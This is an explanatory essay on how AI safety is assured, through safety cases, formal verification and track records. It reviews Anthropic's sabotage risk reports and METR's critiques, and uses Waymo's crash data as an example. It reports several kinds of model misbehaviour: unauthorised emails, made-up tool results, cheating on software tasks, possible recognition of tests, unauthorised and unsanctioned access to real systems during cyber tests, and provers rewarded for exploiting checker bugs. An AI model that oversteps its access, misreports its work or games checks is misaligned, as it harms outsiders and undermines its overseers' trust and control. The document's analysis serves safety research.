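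Barrett and colleagues propose assigning challengers, including some from outside the company, to find flaws in the case. This deals with the bias more directly, because a challenger succeeds by finding a defeater. How well this works depends on what the challengers can see, how long they have and whether they can publish what they find.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 is structured much like a safety case. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had carried out a trial run on earlier models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Sabotage here means a model using powerful access inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The top-level claim is that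 this risk is "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic lists eight pathways to such an outcome, among them undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and distorting government decisions. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complicated the misbehaviour would have to be. Four general claims support its case against all eight.

One claim is that any model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently across situations. People had used earlier and similar models widely without seeing signs of such goals. Anthropic also believes that its training tasks are too narrow to reward the pursuit of power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks for this risk, and none that the model managed to rate scored above 18 out of 100. Finally, researchers who deliberately tried to produce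 misaligned models had found it hard to make the misalignment consistent or subtle.

Anthropic also claims that its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and testing by outsiders. It did find that the model in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and sometimes made up results when a software tool failed. Anthropic thinks eagerness to finish the task explains this misbehaviour well.

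An assessment that finds nothing is weak evidence if the model could have hidden its goals. Anthropic therefore claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of that. The model makes careless mistakes, for instance with dates, which would be odd if it could sustain a deception through thousands of interactions. When researchers told it to complete a suspicious side task without attracting notice, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. The company's auditing methods also caught most of the models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave, including seven out of ten in one exercise, though those models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

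The remaining claim is that Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while Anthropic's monitoring and security are in place. As part of the evidence about the model's abilities, Anthropic reports that none of 16 staff surveyed thought better tooling could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

The invoice case needs all four of its subclaims, but this one relies on two barriers to catastrophe, either of which would be enough. The model probably lacks dangerous goals, and if it has them, it probably cannot act on them without someone noticing. The barriers are not independent. Anthropic accepts that the limits of the model's capabilities "play a central role in many of these arguments", and if the model were much more capable than the company believed, it might be able both to hide its goals and to evade the safeguards.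 If each barrier had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both failing could therefore be higher than the 1 per cent that independence would imply.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acted as an outside challenger. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed with the case against five of the eight pathways and mostly agreed with the rest. But it found significant problems in the reasoning for three of the four general claims, and it was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden its goals.

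METR had two major objections. First, it thought the model might recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. Second, its own tests had found misbehaviour, including cheating in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long software tasks. This misbehaviour was not severe, but it made METR suspect that the alignment assessment had missed other problems.

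The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR did not think a survey of 16 employees would reliably catch a dangerous new capability. Five of the 16 first answered that replacing an entry-level researcher was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

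METR could still accept the overall conclusion, partly because it had evidence from outside the report. People had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. Public use usefully supplements doubtful tests because there is no test for the model to recognise. But a few weeks is a short record, and no such record exists on the day of release. The case Anthropic could have made when it decided to release the model was therefore weaker than METR's agreement might suggest.

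The review also improved the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions, Anthropic revised its text, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but only asked METR to reword one minor point. METR wants companies' rights over future reviews to be limited to redactions, which would make it easier for readers to trust a favourable verdict.

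### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of risk from misalignment to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

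On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

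Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, to motivated reasoning by the models, and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles the eagerness that Anthropic had observed in Opus 4.6 and, in February, had thought unlikely to contribute to any of the eight pathways. The incidents show that eagerness to complete a task can harm outsiders, and they give some reason to doubt how well the company can judge which failings are harmless. They do not refute its February view, since none of them was a catastrophe and Anthropic did not attribute them to a hidden goal.

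Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic was like a weather forecaster who has hardly changed the forecast but trusts the forecasting method less. That is a reasonable basis for raising a risk estimate. The owner of the invoice system should also raise their estimate after discovering that the vendor's last three tests were faulty, even if nobody has found a new fault in the software.

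The August report divides the case into eight claims and treats risk as the product of how likely misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would escape mitigation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous and widespread misalignment that nobody knows about, and a 20 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to contain it. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 1 per cent. But thezvi objects that if the company has failed to detect such misalignment, it has probably failed to contain it too. The chance could then be close to 5 per cent. Anthropic claims only that containment is "somewhat likely" if such misalignment exists, and accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models could secretly undermine oversight.

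In August, Anthropic found a fourth case of unauthorised access, which its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so it had already happened when Anthropic wrote the February report and METR reviewed it. METR was still right about public use, because this incident occurred in a test. But how reassuring the absence of known incidents is depends on how thorough the search for them was. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

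METR also reviewed the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could again veto publication. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. An outsider with the right data can dispute whether progress has doubled more easily than whether a risk is "low" or "very low" when the company has not attached a number to either term.

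## What formal verification proves

Some claims in an assurance case are exact enough to prove. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. A proof can cover every input the specification describes, not only the ones someone tested.

Suppose the vendor of the invoice system puts a small program, a gate, between the AI and the bank. The AI can only propose payments. The gate sends a proposed payment if it is for $5,000 or less, or if the owner has approved it. The vendor wants to prove this statement:

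For every proposal *p*, if the gate sends *p*, then amount(*p*) ≤ $5,000 or the owner has approved *p*.

The proof is short because the gate has only two ways of sending a payment, and the statement is true of both. The proof does not depend on the AI, so the statement holds whatever the AI proposes, even if an update makes the AI much worse or a fraudster deceives it.

Formal verification cannot prove that the system pays only genuine invoices, because whether an invoice is genuine depends on what the firm ordered, what arrived and who sent the bill. A programmer can formalise signs that an invoice is genuine, such as a matching order and delivery record, but a good forgery may have all of them.

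### Four gaps in a proof

The vendor's proof shows that a mathematical model of the gate and its surroundings meets a specification. To rely on the real gate, the owner also needs the specification to capture what the firm wants, the model of the surroundings to be accurate, the running code to match its model, and the proof checker to work.

For example, the specification fails if the AI splits a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000. The gate sends all three without asking the owner, and the theorem is still true. The vendor could cap the daily total the gate sends without approval at, say, $300,000, and prove that the gate respects the cap, but only once someone has thought of the problem.

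Such mistakes are common even in small programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*) had three AI systems work through CLEVER, a set of 161 programming exercises with human-written formal specifications. The systems found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The faulty specifications tended to be too weak, for instance by allowing a program to do anything with unusual inputs. Encouragingly, these results suggest that AI systems might help people review other specifications too.

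The model of the world includes the assumptions that money can leave the account only through the gate and that only the owner can record an approval. If the AI finds the bank password in an old email, it can bypass the gate and pay anyone, even though the proof is still valid. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software but had no proof that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

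A mismatch between model and code can be very small. In the vendor's model, an amount may be any whole number of cents. If the running gate stores amounts as signed 32-bit numbers, $22 million won't fit and will be stored as a negative number, so the gate will let it through. The vendor might also install a different version of the gate from the one in the proof.

Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof assistant Lean, built the compression library lean-zip in about two months in 2026 with some 660 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) explains that the library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under 1 GiB returns the original. Fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, still revealed two faults in 105 million runs, though neither contradicted the theorem. According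 to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), one was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. The other was in an unverified part of the library and allowed a denial-of-service attack.

Proof assistants limit how much people must trust by leaving the final check to a small program called the kernel. But the kernel may have bugs. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 report one that a malicious program could use to get a false theorem accepted, and those of 28 July report another. Ramana Kumar used the later bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the false proof also got past Nanoda, an independent checker. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the problem to Lean's implementation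 rather than its theory, and says the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

A programmer would be unlikely to trigger either bug by accident. But companies now train AI to write proofs by rewarding those that the checker accepts, which also rewards exploiting a bug in the checker. AI can already help find such bugs. Patrick Hulin found the earlier of the two with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

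### Proofs about the network itself

A neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can also try to prove its properties directly. One method takes a range for each input and works out the possible range of each result, layer by layer. If part of a network calculates 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. By repeating such steps, engineers might prove that no small change in the brightness of a scan would make a small network read a 7 as a 1.

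The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. If a later step subtracts this result from an exact copy of itself, the answer is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6 because it does not track that the two are equal. More elaborate methods track some of these relationships but need more computation. Steve Omohundro, a prominent advocate of formal methods for AI safety, accepts that such proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind large language models (comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025).

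For neural networks that control machinery, a certificate may be easier to obtain than a direct proof. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. If it falls at every step, the system must settle down. Engineers can train a second network to find such a function and then check it, which is much less work than finding it. This could help show that a controller keeps a power grid stable. It would not help much with an AI that reads invoices, because nobody has defined exactly what it means to read an invoice correctly.

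### Confining a component that nobody has verified

The gate avoids this problem by limiting what the AI can do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this approach for AI in critical systems. Traditional assurance for these systems may require less than one failure in a billion demands, which takes both testing and a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand machine-learning components that well. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. Alglave and Cousot's guard, which checks the evidence and authority for each action, fits this pattern.

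A guard works best when it can get the facts it needs without AI. The gate can read the amount from the payment message, but a guard against forged invoices has to interpret documents, and a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards may need AI, and suggest using several different guards with simpler ones around them. This helps less if the guards share a weakness, as two forgery detectors trained on similar documents may.

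Someone also has to decide what happens when a guard finds a problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weakened brakes in a car. The monitor alone cannot choose between braking earlier, avoiding dangerous roads and stopping altogether. The choice is easier for the invoice gate, which can usually hold a payment until the owner replies, risking at most a late fee. Some control systems switch to a simple backup controller when a problem is found. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup can always take over in time, not that every choice the main controller makes is safe.

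### Proving what an agent will try to do

Another approach is to build the decision-maker so that people can inspect its reasons. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues do this with programs that have explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, while a separate control system handles tasks such as steering. They have applied the method to satellites, search and rescue, and adaptive cruise control.

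The main idea is to replace a claim about the world with a claim about the agent's beliefs. In logical notation, □ means "always" and **B** means "the agent believes that":

□ ¬bad becomes □ **B** ¬bad

The formula on the left means that nothing bad ever happens, and the one on the right means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues argue that it is most crucial to establish that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They do this with model checking, in which software explores every possible path through a program. They let the agent receive every possible combination of outside information, so they do not need to predict how the world will behave. Where they can, they check the actual program and not just a model of it, which takes longer but reduces the gap between model and code.

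In the invoice system, a neural network could read the documents and report four yes-or-no beliefs to a small decision program: that the invoice matches an order, that the goods arrived, that the account belongs to the supplier, and that the owner has approved the payment. With a fifth belief about whether the amount is above $5,000, there are only 32 combinations to check for a single decision. The vendor could prove that the program never pays without the first three beliefs, and the fourth as well when the amount is above $5,000. The proof doesn't cover whether the beliefs are true, so if a forged letter causes the network to report that a fraudster's account belongs to the supplier, the program will pay the fraudster.

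Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, distinguishes a robot's reliability from its beneficiality, meaning that it tries to help people and not harm them. He thinks formal verification is especially useful for showing beneficiality. One of his examples is a proof that a care robot will always try to wake the human if it believes there is a fire, though the robot may still fail to detect the fire or to wake anyone. Similarly, the vendor could prove that its decision-making program never takes account of whether a supplier has paid the vendor a fee. The error rate would not reveal such a bias.

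Someone must still choose the goals for such a proof. In another of Fisher's examples, a robot ranks saving lives above saving animals, and saving animals above saving property. Verification can show that the robot violates one of these concerns only when every alternative would be at least as bad by the same ranking, but it cannot show that the ranking is right. The method also cannot be applied directly to a large language model, which has no explicit list of beliefs and goals for the software to explore. Asking the model to write down its reasons would not supply such a list, because the text may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

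### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees for much more capable systems. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For the invoice system, it might be that the chance of losing more than $50,000 to fraud in a year is below 1 per cent, given a model of how fraudsters behave.

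Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in systems that could do great harm. Testers had examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before a better theory of engineering reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports calculating risks from a good theory, but it does not necessarily support requiring proof, because, as Dickson observes, structural engineers' models give estimates and not guarantees.

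Dickson's main objection is that nobody can model the most serious threats accurately enough. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating whole human bodies for years, using detailed data about those bodies. In 2022, researchers could simulate little more than 20 minutes of one very simple cell. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone seems harder still, since the answer could end up anywhere.

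Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that a model can be imprecise as long as what it implies is true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature. To rule out a virus, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins could let it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. Omohundro suggests a simpler safeguard, a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list. The invoice gate could likewise pay only accounts that someone has confirmed by phone, though this would delay payments to new suppliers.

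Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted the proposal, objects that advocates use simple, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to show that they are important. He also doubts that anyone can build models that are both conservative enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommends it for tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains.

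The defenders seem right about cases where every dangerous action must pass through a narrow point, such as a payment or an order for DNA, and people can list what is acceptable there. Hatfield-Dodds also seems right that much of what people want from AI doesn't meet these conditions. Even a cautious model is only as reliable as its assumptions, so Ammann recommends monitors that compare the model with what happens and switch the system to a safer mode if the two differ. Researchers at the University of York similarly want a self-driving car to keep checking whether the conditions assumed in its validation still hold, such as when visibility worsens.

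### Proofs written by AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported work on this approach since 2024. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, because general models were improving so quickly (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that an international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for AI-assisted verification, starting with cybersecurity. Dickson's objections matter less for software, which is much easier to model than a human body. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but does not regard it as really an AI safety agenda.

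Verified software was already useful before AI could write the proofs. In tests on a helicopter, attackers failed to break seL4, a verified core for an operating system. Amazon uses verified code to add the random noise that protects people's privacy in one of its data services, according to a talk from Lean (June 2026). The main obstacle has been the work involved, since a single difficult proof can take an expert days.

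AI has largely removed that obstacle for some kinds of proof. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The model had up to 30 attempts at each lemma and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. It proved them all, along with 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved about 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems in easier collections. The software around the model also had to block invalid shortcuts, such as assuming the lemma as an axiom or deleting it.

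People had already stated and proved these lemmas, and the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. Newer systems automate more steps. The one in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) writes Rust programs, translates them into Lean, generates specifications, and then proves or refutes that the programs meet them. The user must still trust the translation and check whether the specifications match what they wanted. This is less of a problem when AI makes an existing program faster, as in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), because the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. Still, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. For example, a vendor can now easily get a proof about its gate, but someone still has to realise that the AI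 could split an invoice into three.

### Whether verification is impossible in principle

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that AI is unverifiable and that "100% accurate verification is not possible, even in theory". Part of the argument concerns undecidability, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can determine for every program whether it obeys a given rule about its behaviour.

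For any program *Q*, one can write a new program that runs *Q* and then, if *Q* finishes, pays $6,000 without approval. The new program breaks the firm's rule if and only if *Q* finishes. A procedure that could check every program against the rule could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

But the vendor only has to verify its own gate, which it can write so that the proof is easy. If a verifier cannot decide whether a version is safe, the vendor can reject it and write a simpler one. Yampolskiy quotes David Jilk's statement that there cannot be "a general automated procedure" for verifying that an agent conforms to a set of rules. That is true, but proofs about particular agents are still possible, such as those of Dennis and colleagues.

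Yampolskiy puts more weight on a regress. A proof is only as trustworthy as its checker, which needs a checker of its own, and so on without end. Lean's bugs show that this is a real problem. But the regress rules out only certainty, which no other source of evidence provides either. A small kernel and several independent checkers can make an undetected error very unlikely. Yampolskiy accepts that verification can provide as much confidence as people are willing to pay for. He also applies the argument to itself, writing that it is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

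He also cites Gerwin Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways, because nobody knows what it will do. This is a good objection to proving such a system safe in every respect, but it does not apply to the gate, whose proof does not depend on predicting what the AI will propose.

The gate doesn't stop the AI from making mistakes on payments of $5,000 or less, which are nearly all of the firm's payments. Proving that fewer than one in 10,000 of these payments will be wrong would require an exact definition of a genuine invoice and a reliable theory of how the network reads one. Nobody has either, so the evidence for that claim has to come mainly from tests and use.

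## What a track record can show

A system's track record is its successes and failures in real use, where there is no test for it to detect. The owner of the invoice system can build one by counting wrong payments, and can use probability theory to make a simple estimate of how many correct payments in a row would support the claim that the system makes at most one error in 10,000.

### How many successes are enough

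Suppose each payment goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* payments in a row are all correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If the error rate were above about 3/*n*, the chance of *n* payments all being correct would be less than 5 per cent. A record of *n* correct payments with no errors therefore rules out such rates at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 correct payments in a row, which would take 150 working days.

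One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 payments, and two raise it to about 63,000. Last year's five errors in 50,000 payments rule out only error rates above about one in 4,800. The test is also hard to pass, because a system that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of making 30,000 payments without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, the system would need a true error rate of about one in 285,000.

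"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with an error rate above one in 10,000 would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the error rate is below one in 10,000. An owner with good reason to expect a bad system might still think that this one had been lucky.

### What the calculation assumes

The payments may not be independent. If the 30,000 payments went to only 300 suppliers, and the system tends to read all of a supplier's invoices correctly or none of them, the record is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) work out what an assessor can claim when unsure about independence. In their example, as the run of successes grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises,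 then eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy.

The calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same, and that the firm finds out about every error. An overpaid supplier may keep quiet, and the firm may discover a fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money two months later. If the firm discovers half of its errors, 30,000 payments without a known error rule out only rates above one in 5,000. Unnecessary caution is even harder to count. When a safety monitor makes a driverless car brake and there is no crash, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so researchers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

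The result applies only to the class of payments that the owner counted. If about 250 payments a year follow a change of bank details, the owner would need 120 years of counting to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of those go wrong.

### Very low failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, pointed out that some safety targets are impossible to demonstrate by testing. The most critical systems on an aircraft may have a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ruling out a higher rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would reduce that to 340 years, which is still longer than the system would be in use.

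Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. The cars would have to drive about five billion miles to show that they were 20 per cent safer than people, allowing for deaths along the way.

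These figures treat the record as the only evidence, as if nobody knew anything about the car before it set off.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually have evidence beyond the track record. They may have verified a simple backup system that stops the car, run simulations, or seen how similar systems performed. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the record, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. A prior that detailed is hard to justify, and when a system has had few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

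In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to defend only a limited statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that a car has met its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

Let *ε* be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, *θ* the assessor's prior confidence that the car achieves it, and *p* the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If the car has had no failures, the least favourable prior considers only two rates. It gives probability *θ* to a rate of exactly *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It gives the rest to a rate just above *p*, because among unacceptable rates that one is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a failure,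 the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues consider a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and calculate how far it must drive without a death to support the weaker claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal needs 69 million miles to become 95 per cent confident in the weaker claim, while someone who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

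The same formula applies to invoices. If the vendor aimed for one error in a million payments and the owner starts out 90 per cent confident that it succeeded, about 7,500 correct payments, or 38 days' worth, would support the claim that the error rate is at most one in 10,000. If the owner starts out 10 per cent confident, it would take about 52,000 correct payments, or 260 days' worth.

The test can be shorter because the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence, which is already close to 95, so the claim rests mainly on whatever justified the 90. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal, however long the test.

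A strong prior can also make a failure more damaging. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the more confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the calculation that ignores prior evidence then requires about 435 million. The assessor's prior allowed that a car meeting its goal might be almost incapable of a fatal crash, so a fatal crash is strong evidence that this car does not meet that goal.

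The owner may care less about the error rate than about whether next month's payments will all be correct. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to find the lowest probability of future success that fits an assessor's evidence. Suppose the owner is 90 per cent confident that the system makes at most one error in a million payments, and then sees 30,000 correct ones. The chance that next month's 4,200 payments will all be correct is at least 99 per cent. An owner who knew only that the error rate was below one in 10,000 would have to allow for a one-in-three chance of at least one error that month. The least favourable prior for this question differs from the one for the error rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one question to answer another can produce overconfidence.

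### Waymo's record on injuries

We can now test these ideas against the record of driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, than its benchmark for human drivers.

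The first figure amounts to about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the benchmark.

Counting a driverless car's crashes is easier than finding a fair human crash rate to compare them with. In peer-reviewed papers, Waymo's researchers calculate human rates from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo drives. They leave out freeways, give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and count crashes regardless of fault. Operators of driverless cars have had to report even very minor collisions to the federal regulator, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the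 human rate for injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison less favorable to its cars.

The method does not adjust for time of day, and the benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is appropriate for testing whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but not for comparing it with a sober driver in a new car. Old cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

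Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40 per cent less likely to have another vehicle run into them.

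The reduction varied between cities, which the average does not show. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and that the cars did slightly worse than people in Austin, though the sample there was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

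Both analyses also depend on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage figures. Independent researchers have checked the reasoning more thoroughly than the data, although the regulator can investigate gaps in the reports.

### Harm that the count leaves out

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) is a journalist's review of reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The mistakes Waymo's cars did make were mostly stopping in a bad place or for too long.

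In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Waymo's comparison would not include this crash, because it covers only collisions in which something touches the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so including them for Waymo alone would be unfair. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the comparison omits a kind of harm that is more typical of driverless cars. The owner of the invoice system could make a similar mistake by counting wrong payments but not the genuine suppliers who stopped delivering because the system held their invoices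 for weeks.

### Why the record shows less about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its vehicles have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when an SUV driver crashed into the queue at high speed, killing one person and injuring five. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died.

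Both deaths belong in the comparison, even though neither seems to have been Waymo's fault. The human death rate includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so the comparison has to include such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers or for neither.

At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo has had only two fatal crashes, its true rate could plausibly be between about an eighth of the human rate and twice the human rate. This comparison is rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

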